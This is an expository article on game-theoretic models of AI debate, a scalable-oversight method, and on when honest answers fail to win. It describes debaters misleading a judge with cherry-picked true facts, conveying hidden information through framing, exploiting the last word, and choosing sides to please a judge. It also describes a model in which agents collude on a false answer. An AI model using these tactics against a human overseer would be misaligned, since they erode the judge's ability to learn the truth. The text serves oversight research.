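# Formal debate games in which truth-telling is not the winning strategy

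## Debate as a game, and what it means for the truth to win

A debate game is a mathematical model of an argument between two well-informed debaters before a judge who knows less than they do. The judge picks the winner, and each debater wants only to win. The question is when the judge will still end up with a true answer.

The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to mark. Two AI systems argue over the answer in front of a human judge who could not have evaluated it alone, and the system the judge prefers gets the reward. Irving told Quanta Magazine that debate was a variant of Christiano's earlier scheme for breaking hard questions into easier ones, in which the successive arguments break the question down. In one of the paper's examples, the question is where to go on holiday.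 Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge knew none of this beforehand and only had to follow each step.

The scheme rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a claim to test in each setting. If it holds, they hope the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. After training, a user can take the answer without running the debate. Experiments so far have found gains in some settings and none in others, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). But whether truth wins is partly a mathematical question, because the rules of a debate determine which answers earn a reward.

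### Zero-sum games and their value

A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is always the other's loss, so a single number, the payoff to the first player, describes any result. A strategy is a complete plan for playing, which may include random choices. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

Take a yes-or-no question and a judge who scores each debater between −1 and 1. Suppose that when the debaters disagree, the one with the true answer scores 0.6 and the other −0.6, and that when they agree both score 0. The payoffs to debater 1 are then:

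| | Debater 2 gives the true answer | Debater 2 gives the false answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debater 1 gives the true answer | 0 | 0.6 |
| Debater 1 gives the false answer | −0.6 | 0 |

Each debater scores 0.6 more with the true answer than with the false one, whatever the other does. So both tell the truth, and this is the only equilibrium. Its payoff of 0 is the value of the game, which is the most debater 1 can guarantee against any opponent and the most debater 2 can be forced to concede. A zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but they all give the same expected payoff, so we can speak of *the* value and call a strategy optimal if it secures that value.

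If the judge instead finds the false answer slightly more persuasive, the 0.6 becomes −0.2. Both debaters then lie, but the value is still 0, so an observer who saw only the scores could not tell the two games apart.

### The general model

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, gave the proposal a general definition. The designer of a debate has to take as given a set of possible worlds, a prior probability distribution π over them, and the questions and answers. Also given is a function τ(q, a, w), which measures how far answer a to question q deviates from the truth in world w; it is 0 for a correct answer and positive for a wrong one. The last given is a set of experiments, which are checks that take little effort and narrow down which world is the actual one. If the question is which restaurant to visit, τ could be how dissatisfied the diner would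 be at the restaurant named, and an experiment could be comparing two menus.

The designer controls the rest: the question and the legal answers, the language the debaters may use, the protocol that says which arguments are allowed at each point, the condition for stopping, the rule for picking an experiment, and the payoffs. Software can enforce some of these rules, such as a ban on repeating a sentence word for word or a fixed number of rounds. Others need a judge, such as a ban on rephrasing an earlier sentence or a rule that the debate ends when nobody has anything relevant left to say. Kovařík and Carey still treat the judge as a fixed part of the rules, with no strategy or payoff, rather than as a player.

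Play then goes through seven steps.

1. Both debaters learn the question q and the actual world w, which is a random draw from π.
2. They pick their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same time.
3. They take turns making arguments until the stopping condition holds.
4. The judge runs one experiment, which the designer's rule selects in light of the dialogue.
5. The dialogue and the experiment's result fix a payoff between −1 and 1 for debater 1, and debater 2 gets the negative of it.
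6. The answer of the debater with the higher payoff becomes the outcome of the debate. A coin toss settles ties.
7. The debate error is τ for that outcome, the distance between the answer that won and the truth.

Step 1 is the most generous assumption, since debaters who know everything about the world also know what the diner likes. Kovařík and Carey say that questions about human preferences fit this assumption badly, and they list it as one of several that could be relaxed. They also mention letting one debater see the opponent's answer before choosing, or allowing a judge to throw out a debate that looks suspicious or uninformative. Most of their analysis concerns a much narrower case, feature debate, in which each argument reveals one elementary fact about the world.

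### Two phases

Steps 2 and 3 are different kinds of game, and separating them makes the debate easier to analyze. Once the question, the world and the two answers are fixed, payoffs depend only on the arguments that follow. Both debaters hear every argument, so this argumentation phase is a sequential game with perfect information, like chess, and one can solve it by working backwards from the end.

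Suppose the debater with the true answer speaks first and has two possible arguments, x and y, and the opponent has two possible replies to each. After x, the replies lead to payoffs of 0.9 or −0.4 for the first speaker. After y, they lead to 0.7 or 0.4. The opponent will choose the reply that gives the first speaker the lower payoff, so x is worth −0.4 and y is worth 0.4. The first speaker should therefore choose y, even though x can lead to the game's highest payoff, and the value of this argumentation phase is 0.4. Suppose that with the speaking order reversed, the value to the same debater is 0.8. If a coin toss decides who speaks first, the true answer is worth 0.6 on average against the false one, which is the number in the table above.

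Each cell of the table contains v(a₁, a₂), the value to debater 1 of a debate in which debater 1 argues for a₁ and debater 2 argues for a₂. Debaters who expect optimal argument on both sides can treat the answering phase as a matrix game with these values as payoffs. If the order of speaking is random and the rules treat both debaters alike, swapping the answers swaps the payoffs, so v(a₂, a₁) = −v(a₁, a₂). If both debaters give the same answer, v(a, a) = −v(a, a), so v(a, a) = 0. A symmetric matrix game like this always has value 0, whichever answers win.

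All this assumes that the debaters can search the whole tree of arguments. Irving and colleagues note that real systems with limited capacity may behave as though information were hidden even when none is, which is one reason they refer to Nash equilibria rather than just optimal play.

### Truth-promoting debates

Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting in a given world if the debate error is zero in every dialogue that any equilibrium can produce there. With a tolerance ε, the error may be at most ε. A debate is truth-promoting without qualification, which is the worst-case standard, if this holds in every world the prior allows. The weaker standard is truth promotion *in expectation*, which requires that the error averaged over worlds and dialogues be at most ε for every equilibrium.

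A truth-promoting debate requires honesty in every equilibrium, so a debate can fail the test even if honesty is one equilibrium. For example, if a judge ignores the arguments and gives both sides 0, telling the truth is optimal, but so is any lie.

The phrase "every dialogue" matters when debaters randomise. Suppose a question has one true answer, T, and two false ones, F and G. In argument, F beats T, G beats F, and T beats G, each by a payoff of 1. This is rock-paper-scissors, and in its only equilibrium each debater picks each answer a third of the time. The true answer is then the outcome in one debate out of three. If a false answer counts as an error of 1, the worst-case error is 1 and the average error is 2/3.

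The gap between the two standards can be far wider. If a debate finds the truth in every world except one, and that world has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, the average error is at most 0.001 but the worst-case error may be 1. Which figure matters depends on the consequences of a wrong answer and on whether the prior reliably describes the questions people will actually ask.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) defines a debate protocol as successful if, in every equilibrium, the answering debater is right on almost all questions drawn from some distribution. For yes-or-no questions, where an error is either 0 or 1, this is close to truth promotion in expectation. The paper's theorem uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. Each dishonest strategy therefore has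 a winning reply, but different strategies may need different replies. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) requires more. The guarantee must hold on each individual question, and honesty must be a dominant strategy, meaning a single strategy that succeeds against any opponent. The paper's protocol achieves this with overwhelming probability for claims that break down into sub-claims in a suitably stable way.

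None of these standards covers how debaters learn to play well. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier work assumes the debaters already know the judge's rule, even though debate was proposed as a training method. When debaters have to learn the rule from verdicts, in some cases two opponents never learn the right answers, while two cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. An equilibrium result shows where training should end up, but not that training will get there.

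### Three different failures

"The truth loses" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

The plainest is that a false answer wins. The judge started without an opinion, or with a correct one, and now accepts something untrue.

Another possibility is that an uninformative answer wins. If the answers to a yes-or-no question are probabilities, both debaters may find it optimal to answer 1/2. If the truth is 1, the debate error is then 1/2, even if the judge began at 1/2 and the debate only wasted time. Debate error measures how far the final answer is from the truth, regardless of where the judge began, so an error of 1/2 does not necessarily mean that the debate misled the judge.

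Irving and colleagues consider honest ignorance acceptable and successful lies potentially disastrous, so they want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend the admission. In their example, Alice and Bob have a 100-step debate about who wins a long board game, and Alice says the game will take too long to settle. They then play it out, with Alice stalling and Bob trying to win fast. Bob refutes her if he wins within the limit. Otherwise, she has shown that the debate was too short to settle the question. The defence has to be hard, because debaters would always plead ignorance if the judge always accepted it. It would be easy to notice if debaters pleaded ignorance too often, but it might not be if they did so too rarely, because nobody outside the debate knows which questions warrant it.

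The third failure is that true statements can lead the judge to a false view. Suppose 97% of a restaurant's reviews are favourable if it is good and half are if it is poor, and the judge starts out undecided. The restaurant is in fact good, but one debater quotes three genuine unfavourable reviews. A naive judge, who updates correctly on each fact but ignores that a debater picked it, treats the reviews as a random sample. Three bad reviews in a row are about 4,600 times likelier from a poor restaurant, so this judge becomes more than 99.9% sure that the restaurant is poor. The opponent would need 13 favourable reviews to offset them. A strategic judge, who also considers why the debater chose these three, would change their view much less. Banning lies would not prevent this failure, though it might completely fix a debate in which false statements had misled the judge.

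A debater can also select true claims to affect something other than the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a debater who wins with the correct answer, but chooses and frames correct claims to convey information on a matter the judge never asked about. In the protocol it examines, the amount conveyed can be tiny in each round, yet the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper measures information that reaches the judge, which need not be misleading. Still, debate error would not register any of it, because τ depends only on the answer to the question.

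### Chosen answers and assigned answers

In the 2018 proposal and in Kovařík and Carey's model, debaters choose what to argue for, and both may choose the same thing. Irving and colleagues consider this an advantage: "No one is forced to lie." Courtrooms, debating clubs and most experiments work differently. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) describes how people often ask one party to argue each side, even when neither had any prior connection to it, because they expect the party on the right side to generally have more and better arguments.

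When two debaters are assigned opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must argue for the false answer. An equilibrium in which both tell the truth is therefore undefined, but we can still ask whether the debater assigned the true answer wins.

An assigned debate between strong players estimates one entry in the table, v(true, false). If the true answer has a positive value against every false answer, then truth is the only equilibrium of the game with free choice, because a debater who lied even occasionally would lose on average to an opponent who never did. Irving and colleagues use this reasoning for their small image experiment, in which they assign one debater to be honest and the other to lie. They argue that if the honest debater can beat every liar, honesty is the best strategy.

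Truth-telling is an equilibrium only if the truth beats every false answer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) turned multiple-choice questions into two-way debates by pairing the correct option with one wrong option picked at random. This tests the truth against a typical falsehood, but a debater with a free choice would look for the most persuasive one.

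Kenton and colleagues also tried a halfway arrangement called open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given if asked directly and the other is assigned the opposite answer. Lechner and colleagues describe a similar division in the theoretical protocols, where a proposer picks the answer and a responder has to attack it. Truth-telling can be an equilibrium choice for the proposer in such a game, but never for the responder when the proposer is right. Kenton and colleagues left to future work the version in which both debaters choose freely and may agree.

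When debaters can choose which side to argue, their own beliefs matter too. In Kovařík and Carey's model everyone knows the true state of the world, so defending a false answer is always lying. A real system may sincerely believe the wrong answer and defend it without lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, first recorded the views of four language models on moral and other contested questions. They then described a judge likely to hold the opposite view and let the models pick a side. The models tended to pick the side that suited the judge. This suggests that a debater free to choose will put the judge's leanings ahead of its own opinion, as one would expect of a player who wants to win. It isn't evidence that falsehood wins, because such questions have no agreed true answer.

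Agreement between debaters does not prove that their answer is true either. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, objects that Kovařík and Carey let the designer choose the debaters' preferences, and instead analyses agents that have their own. Each agent wants the human to pick its answer and also has a slight preference about whether the human ends up right, so the game is not exactly zero-sum. The agents commit in turn to one of two possible answers, and the judge is naive. If all agents give the same answer, the judge accepts it without hearing arguments. Suppose that evidence for the truth is slightly more persuasive than evidence for the falsehood, and that the agents slightly prefer the human to be wrong. With two agents, both commit to the true answer, because the true side would win any argument between them. With three, the majority would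 win any argument whichever answer it defended, so all three commit to the false answer.

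## Feature debate: the rules, the best play and the last word

In a feature debate, a debater's only move is to pick an elementary fact about the world and report it truthfully. Kovařík and Carey took the idea from Irving and colleagues' image experiment, where the world is a picture of a handwritten digit, the features are its pixels and the question is which digit it shows. They offer it as a toy model that is simple enough to solve but still reproduces some of the ways realistic debates go wrong.

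### The rules

A world w is an infinite list of features w₁, w₂, w₃, …, each a number between 0 and 1. The prior π gives the probability of each possible list. A question is a function f that assigns every world a number between 0 and 1, and its correct answer is f(w). An answer a is also a number between 0 and 1, and its debate error is its distance from the correct answer, |f(w) − a|.

This covers many kinds of questions. For a yes-or-no question, f is 1 in the worlds where the answer is yes and 0 in the others. Questions of the form "how likely is it that…" or "to what degree…" fit directly. For a measurement, such as the distance to the Moon, one can rescale the possible values to between 0 and 1. A question whose answer contains several numbers becomes several debates.

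Usually f depends on only a few features. A debater with nothing helpful left to show can always reveal one of the others, so neither debater is ever forced to reveal a feature that helps the opponent.

The debaters see w and choose their answers a₁ and a₂ at the same time. A coin toss decides who speaks first. They then take turns revealing features, never one that is already out, until each has made N arguments. The judge has no patience for more than these 2N. At that point the judge forms the posterior mean of f, written f̂, which is the average of f over all the worlds that fit the revealed values, weighted by the prior. Debater 1 receives

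|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and debater 2 receives the negative of that. If the judge ends at 0.7, for example, and the answers were 0.9 and 0.4, debater 1 is off by 0.2 and debater 2 by 0.3, so debater 1 gets 0.1.

A debater's payoff is therefore higher when their own answer is close to the judge's final belief and their opponent's is far from it. The true value f(w) doesn't appear in the payoff and affects the result only through the features the debaters can show.

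Kovařík and Carey leave lying out of the model because they conclude it would never be optimal. The judge can check one feature per debate. If a debater reports a false value, the opponent, who knows the world, can point it out, and the judge can check that feature and penalise the liar. This reasoning assumes that the check is reliable, that the penalty is large enough, and that the opponent can object even to the last argument.

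The other big simplification is that the judge is naive, like the one who mistook three hand-picked restaurant reviews for a random sample. Everything below assumes such a judge and may not hold for a strategic one.

### Two extreme final beliefs

Suppose the debaters have given different answers. Call the one with the higher answer High and the other Low. High wants the judge's final belief to be as high as possible and Low wants it as low as possible, for reasons that the payoff formula will make precise in a moment. With optimal play on both sides, the final belief depends only on who speaks first, so there are two numbers to work out:

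- L = max min … max min f̂, the final belief when High speaks first and Low has the last word;
- H = min max … min max f̂, the final belief when Low speaks first and High has the last word.

Each "max" is a turn on which High picks the feature that leads to the highest final belief, given how both will play afterwards, and each "min" is a turn on which Low picks the one that leads to the lowest. Each line has 2N turns. Both numbers depend on the world, because the world determines what the players can reveal.

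L is never greater than H, which means that speaking second is never a disadvantage. This is easiest to see with N = 1. Let i be the feature High would reveal if High spoke first. Low would then respond with the feature that, alongside i, hurts High most. If High speaks second instead, High can still make sure the judge sees i, by revealing it unless Low already has. If Low has revealed i, High picks the other feature. Otherwise Low has picked it, and it can't hurt High more than Low's best response to i would. Either way, High does at least as well as when speaking first. Similar reasoning works for longer debates.

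### Which answers are optimal

The optimal answers are exactly the numbers from L to H, inclusive (Kovařík and Carey, Lemma 8). The proof has three steps.

The debaters push the final belief in opposite directions. Suppose High answered b and Low answered a, with a < b. If the final belief is at or below a, High loses b − a. If it is at or above b, High wins b − a. In between, High's payoff rises steadily as the belief rises. So a higher belief never hurts High and never helps Low. Where the payoff is flat, the debaters are indifferent, and we can assume they keep pushing anyway.

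Second, the coin toss makes the two final beliefs equally likely. One speaking order leads to H and the other to L, whichever debater gave the higher answer. Debater 1's expected payoff is the average of the payoff formula over these two cases:

½(|L − a₂| + |H − a₂|) − ½(|L − a₁| + |H − a₁|).

The first half of this expression contains only the opponent's answer, and the second half contains only debater 1's. Debater 1's best choice is therefore to minimize the sum of the distances from a₁ to L and to H, whatever the opponent does.

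Third, that sum is easy to minimise. For any point between L and H, the two distances add up to H − L. For a point outside, they add up to H − L plus twice the distance to the nearer end. So debater 1's expected payoff comes to

(distance of a₂ from the interval) − (distance of a₁ from the interval).

Every answer inside the interval is equally good, and every answer outside it is strictly worse, whatever the opponent answers. This proves the lemma. (Kovařík and Carey's printed version of the last formula has an extra factor of ½, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

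The formula also gives the average loss from telling the truth when the truth lies outside the interval. Against an opponent who answers inside the interval, this loss equals the distance between the truth and the interval.

The debate error follows from the lemma. In equilibrium both debaters answer somewhere in the interval, so the winning answer is in there too. Both may answer L, and both may answer H, so either end can be the outcome. The point of an interval that is farthest from the truth is always one of its ends. In the worst case, then, the error is

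the larger of |L − f(w)| and |H − f(w)|.

The worst-case error is zero only if L and H both equal the truth. If the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.8 and the truth is 0.5, an honest answer is optimal, but answers of 0.2 and 0.8 are too, so the worst-case error is 0.3. If the truth is 0, an honest answer loses 0.2 on average, and the worst-case error is 0.8.

These results depend on the payoff rule. Kovařík and Carey mention another rule, which splits the reward between the debaters in inverse proportion to their distances from the judge's belief, and expect it might give different results.

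### A majority of three

Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ each independently be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let every other feature be filler. The question is whether most of the three are 1, so f is 1 if at least two of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. In the actual world they are (1, 1, 0), so the true answer is 1.

With N = 1 the judge hears two arguments. These are all the pairs of features the judge might see, and the belief that results:

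| Revealed | Judge's final belief |
| --- | --- |
| Both 1s | 1 |
| A 1 and the 0 | 1/2 |
| A 1 and a filler | 3/4 |
| The 0 and a filler | 1/4 |
| Two fillers | 1/2 |

In the third row, for instance, the majority is 1 unless both of the unseen features are 0, which has probability 1/4.

Suppose High speaks first. If High reveals a 1, Low's best reply is the 0, and the judge ends at 1/2. If High opens with the 0, Low reveals a filler and the judge ends at 1/4. Opening with a filler also leads to 1/4, because Low then reveals the 0. High's best opening is a 1, so L = 1/2.

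Now Low speaks first. If Low reveals the 0, High replies with a 1 and the judge's belief again ends at 1/2. If Low opens with a filler instead, High can raise the belief to 3/4, and if Low opens with a 1, High can complete the majority and raise it to 1. Low therefore opens with the 0, so H = 1/2.

The interval has shrunk to a single point, 1/2, which is the only optimal answer. The debate error is also 1/2. An honest debater who answers 1 against an opponent who answers 1/2 loses 1/2, no matter who speaks first. Two honest debaters would tie, but either could gain 1/2 by changing their answer to 1/2, so honesty isn't an equilibrium.

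This debate went wrong because the judge never learned the third feature, not because the judge was naive. Naivety only affects the judge's belief halfway through. When Low opens with the 0, the naive judge's belief in a majority of 1s drops to 1/4, as it should for a feature picked blindly. Suppose instead that a judge knows Low will show a 0 whenever there is one, picking at random if there are several. This judge learns only that the three features are not all 1. That leaves seven equally likely worlds, three of which have a majority of 1s, so the judge's belief is 3/7. High then shows a 1, picked in the same way. Six worlds contain both a 0 and a 1, and half of them have a majority of 1s, so this judge ends at 1/2, as the naive judge does.

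With N = 2, the judge hears four arguments instead of two, and High can use its two turns to show the two 1s. Nothing Low reveals can prevent this, and two 1s decide the outcome whatever the third feature is. The judge ends at 1 in either order, so L and H are both 1 and the only optimal answer is the true one.

### The last word

The order of speakers makes no difference in the majority example, but it does in the following one. Two routes lead to a town, each across two bridges, and each bridge is open with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The question is whether one can reach the town, so f is 1 if both bridges on at least one route are open and 0 otherwise. In the actual world, each route has one open bridge and one closed bridge, so the true answer is 0.

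Suppose again that N = 1. If High speaks first and reveals an open bridge, Low reveals the closed bridge on the same route. This rules out that route, so High's evidence no longer helps, and the judge ends at 1/4, the probability that the unseen route is open. If Low speaks first and reveals a closed bridge, High reveals the open bridge on the other route. That route now depends on a single unseen bridge, so the judge ends at 1/2. Neither debater has a better opening, so L = 1/4, H = 1/2, and the worst-case error is 1/2.

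Low wants both arguments to be about the same route and High wants them to be about different ones, so the second speaker gains by choosing a route after seeing the first speaker's choice. If N = 2, Low has time to show both closed bridges. The judge then ends at 0 in either order, so there is no error and no advantage to speaking second.

In general, suppose two optimal debaters give different answers, both inside the interval. If High speaks second, the final belief is H, which is at or above both answers, so High wins the gap between them. If Low speaks second, the final belief is L, and Low wins the gap. The second speaker's payoff is therefore |a₁ − a₂| (Kovařík and Carey, Corollary 11). In the bridge example, if one debater answers 1/4 and the other 1/2, the second speaker gains 1/4. The gap can be as wide as the interval itself, H − L, and Kovařík and Carey give an extreme case in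 which the interval runs from 0 to 1.

The answer with the higher payoff becomes the outcome, so the coin toss that decides who speaks second also decides which answer the user receives. The toss makes the debate fair to the debaters by giving them equal average payoffs, but it does not help the user.

A fixed speaking order would be worse for the debater who goes first. Kovařík and Carey note that the second speaker would then choose L or H by coin toss, while the first speaker would answer somewhere in the interval, at the midpoint on average. On average, the second speaker would win half the width of the interval. In the bridge example, the first speaker can always answer 3/8 and will always lose 1/8. If the true answer were exactly at the midpoint, it would be a good choice for the first speaker, but it would never be the outcome of the debate.

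### Reversing the order as a test

Usually nobody outside the debate knows the truth, so nobody can measure the debate error directly. The effect of the speaking order is measurable, and it sets a minimum for the error. Wherever the truth lies, it is at least (H − L)/2 from one end of the interval. Either end can be the outcome, so the worst-case error is at least half the interval's width. It equals half the width only when the truth is at the midpoint.

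Kovařík and Carey draw a practical rule from this. If reversing the order of the arguments changes the debaters' payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting.

To apply the rule, one would hold the debate twice with the same question and answers, switching who speaks first, and compare the payoffs. A change of one unit in the judge's final belief changes a debater's payoff by at most two units. So if reversing the order changes a debater's payoff by s, the interval is at least s/2 wide and the worst-case error is at least s/4. Suppose one debater in the bridge example must argue for 1 and the other for 0. The debater arguing for 1 gets −1/2 when speaking first and 0 when speaking second. The change is 1/2, so the worst-case error must be at least 1/8. The actual worst-case error is four times that, because the truth lies well outside the interval.

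The test works best with assigned answers at opposite ends of the scale, because the judge's belief then moves across the whole interval and the payoffs reflect the full movement. Debaters who choose freely may both give the same answer, in which case they score 0 in either order and the test detects nothing, however wide the interval is. A small order effect also does not prove that a debate is sound. In the majority example with N = 1, the order has no effect, but the answer is still wrong by 1/2.

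The theory also assumes optimal debaters. Weaker debaters may do better when they go second because the last move is the easiest to plan, with no reply to anticipate. In that case, an order effect reflects the debaters' skill as well as the question.

### Order effects with real judges

The test is clean because the judge's final belief in a feature debate depends only on which features have been revealed, not on their order. Any effect of speaking order therefore comes from the debaters, who choose different features when they speak in a different position.

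Real judges are not like that, and Kovařík and Carey point out that realistic debates might favour the first speaker, because first impressions anchor a judge's view. An experiment can separate this anchoring from the advantage of the last word only if it distinguishes between reordering finished arguments, which tests how order affects the judge, and having the debaters argue again in the new order, which also lets them use the last word.

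In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) prepared every debate in both orders to offset any bias of this kind. The debaters wrote each round's arguments at the same time, without seeing each other's. Because the arguments are the same in both versions, any effect of order can only come from how the judge reads them.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), language models decided legal disputes after other models presented arguments. Eight of the judges significantly favoured one position over the other. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments also affected decisions in ways that a steady preference for one position could not explain. Someone who saw only that a verdict had flipped could easily mistake these effects for a last-mover advantage.

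For debaters who do reply to each other, the evidence is mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, also had each pair of their four language models hold 290 debates in which one debater always replied to the other. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favoured the second speaker well beyond chance in five of the six pairings. This could reflect a last-mover advantage, but the design allows another explanation. First speakers had often picked a side to suit the judge described beforehand, although the actual judge had no such character, and second speakers got the other side. The same experiments found models more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, so first speakers may have been at a disadvantage because of the sides they had picked.

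Kenton and colleagues also expected the second speaker to have an edge, since nobody can rebut the final argument. Yet their judges were about as accurate when debaters wrote in turn as when they wrote simultaneously. They also generated fresh debates with the order reversed, which is much closer to the test the theory calls for, and found no significant change in average accuracy. But average accuracy is the wrong measure of this effect, because even in the runs with a single order, they had randomised whether the correct answer came first. If the last word helps the truth in half of the debates and the falsehood in the other half, the two effects cancel out, and accuracy stays the same even if the order decides many individual verdicts. To find a last-mover advantage, one has to compare the verdicts on each question under the two orders.

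## Questions on which the true answer loses

Whether the truth wins a feature debate depends mostly on how many facts the honest debater needs to show. Kovařík and Carey's Proposition 9 states that a debate is truth-promoting if the question depends on at most N features, where N is the number of arguments each debater may make. Either debater can then reveal all the relevant features alone, so neither can keep the judge's final belief above or below the correct answer, f(w), whoever speaks first. The two possible final beliefs, L and H, therefore both equal f(w), and by the lemma on optimal answers, the truth is the only optimal answer.

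### What the honest debater has to show

Proposition 9 requires a longer debate than many questions need. The answer depended on three features in the majority example and four in the bridge example, but two arguments from each debater were enough in both.

Whether the true answer loses depends on the size of a certificate, which is a set of features whose values settle the answer whatever the other features are. The idea comes from research on how much of an input one has to read to compute a function. *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity* (Buhrman and de Wolf, 2002) gives the example of a function that is 1 if at least one of n bits is 1. A single 1 is a certificate for the answer 1, but a certificate for the answer 0 must include all n bits.

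Truth wins in a given world if that world has a certificate of at most N features. Kovařík and Carey don't state this version of their result, but one can derive it from their lemma:

1. High, who wants the judge's belief to be high, can reveal the whole certificate in N turns. If Low reveals part of it, High just has less to do. So L and H are both at least f(w).
2. Low can do the same, so L and H are both at most f(w).
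3. Both therefore equal f(w), and the debate error is zero.

For a yes-or-no question, only the debater on the true side has any reason to reveal the certificate. The converse also holds for such questions if the judge's prior doesn't rule out any combination of the relevant features. If every certificate has more than N features, the opponent can use every turn for fillers. The judge then sees at most N relevant features, too few to determine the answer, and is left with some doubt, the amount of which depends on the prior.

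A liar in a feature debate can't prove a false answer, because the false side never has a certificate. Arora and Barak (2006) point out in *Decision Trees* that any certificate for 0 must share a feature with any certificate for 1 and give it the opposite value, since otherwise both could hold at once. The liar can only leave the judge in doubt about the truth, which works best when the truth takes a long time to prove.

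The length of a proof can depend on which answer is true. Arora and Barak's example is whether a network is connected. With 20 towns, the question is whether one can drive from any town to any other, and each feature shows the judge whether a road joins a particular pair of towns. There are 190 pairs. If the towns are connected, 19 well-chosen roads prove it. If they form two groups of ten, with roads between all towns in the same group and none between the groups, proving that they are not connected requires checking all 100 pairs that have one town in each group. With N = 50, the true answer wins whenever the network is connected and loses in this divided one.

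Certificates also limit how much work a feature debate can save. Arora and Barak describe a question built from alternating layers of "both of these" and "either of these"; the bridge example is a small case. With ten layers, the question depends on 1,024 features, and a judge investigating alone may have to check them all. Either answer has a certificate of 32 features, so a debate with N = 32 always finds the truth. The saving can't be much larger than this, because a judge who knows the question's structure can settle it alone in at most N² checks if the features are binary and every world has a certificate of at most N features.

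The judge picks a possible certificate for "no" and checks all its features. If they have the right values, the answer is no. Otherwise, the check has either contradicted each possible "yes" certificate or left it with one feature fewer to verify, because every "yes" certificate shares a feature with the one just checked. The judge then repeats this with another possible "no" certificate, and after at most N repetitions nothing is left to check. Here 32² is 1,024, so this example reaches the limit. Rules that let debaters challenge each other's claims can save far more. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that comes to about 13 bits for this question.

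### One feature too many

If a question depends on N + 1 features, the guarantee can fail completely. The debate error can then be 1, the largest possible value, in the worst world, and for some questions it averages 1/2 over all worlds (Kovařík and Carey, Proposition 10).

In the worst-world example, each feature is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the question is whether the N + 1 relevant features are all exactly 1. The probability that any one feature is exactly 1 is zero. If they all are, the true answer is 1. The honest debater can show N of them, but the judge still assigns zero probability to the last one being 1 and ends at 0, so the error is 1.

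Kovařík and Carey also suggest a question whose answer varies smoothly between 0 and 1, calculated by multiplying together a high power of each feature. With the 99th power, the answer is 1 if all the features are 1 and lower otherwise. If all the features are 1 but one remains hidden, the judge's final estimate is 1/100, so the error is 0.99. They also suggest fair binary features, but one hidden feature would then leave the judge at 1/2, and the error would be only 1/2. The error is near 1 only if the judge considers the missing fact improbable.

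The average of 1/2 comes from a different kind of question, parity. To model ways that realistic debates go wrong, Kovařík and Carey use conjunction questions, parity questions and questions on which one side can stall.

### Conjunction: when one side needs every fact

A machine has ten parts and runs only if they all work. Each part works with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Suppose they all work and N = 5.

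The honest debater shows five working parts, and each one doubles the judge's belief that the machine runs, raising it from 1/1,024 to 1/32. The opponent has no evidence against the machine and needs only to show fillers. Speaking order makes no difference, so L and H are both 1/32, and 1/32 is the only optimal answer. The error is 31/32, or about 0.97, and an honest debater who answers 1 against an opponent who answers 1/32 loses that same amount. With N = 9, the judge's belief would still reach only 1/2, and N must reach 10 for the true answer to win.

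Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a much longer argument than the other. To prove that a machine runs, a debater has to show that every part works, while the opponent only has to point to one broken part. Claims that a proof has no mistakes or that a program has no bugs have the same form.

Yet this debate has a tiny average error. In the other 1,023 worlds, at least one part is broken, Low points it out, and the judge correctly ends at exactly 0. The average error is therefore 1/1,024 × 31/32, or about 0.00095. Always answering "no" without a debate would give an average error of about 0.00098, so almost all of the apparent accuracy comes from how rarely such a machine runs.

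If the parts are more reliable and each works with probability 0.9, the machine runs in about 35% of worlds. In those worlds, seeing five working parts raises the judge's probability that the machine runs to 0.59. The worst-case error falls from 0.97 to 0.41, but the average error rises to 0.14, about 150 times its earlier value. People are more likely to debate whether a machine runs when it has a fair chance of running, so this second version is probably closer to actual use.

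Conjunctions remain difficult when debaters argue about sub-claims instead of revealing features. Li and colleagues use fractional block sensitivity to measure how easily a conclusion flips when a few of the sub-claims behind it are wrong. For a conjunction of n sub-claims that a debater presents as all true, the sensitivity is n, the highest possible value. If one sub-claim is false, a checker who picks one at random has a 1-in-n chance of finding it. For a majority vote in which two thirds of the sub-claims are supposed to be true, the sensitivity is only 4, regardless of the number of sub-claims.

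A true answer that isn't a conjunction can also lose if the judge initially considers it improbable. In Sornwanee's model, the judge keeps a score for each answer, which starts at the natural logarithm of its prior probability. Each piece of evidence for a false answer adds 1 to its score, and each piece for the true answer adds 1 + λ. The judge picks the answer with the higher score. Suppose the true answer has a prior probability of 10%, the false one has 90%, and λ is 0.1. The false answer then starts about 2.2 ahead. A lone adviser who argues for the truth can close this gap with two pieces of evidence. In a debate, the false side adds evidence too, so the true side gains only 0.1 per round and needs 22 rounds.

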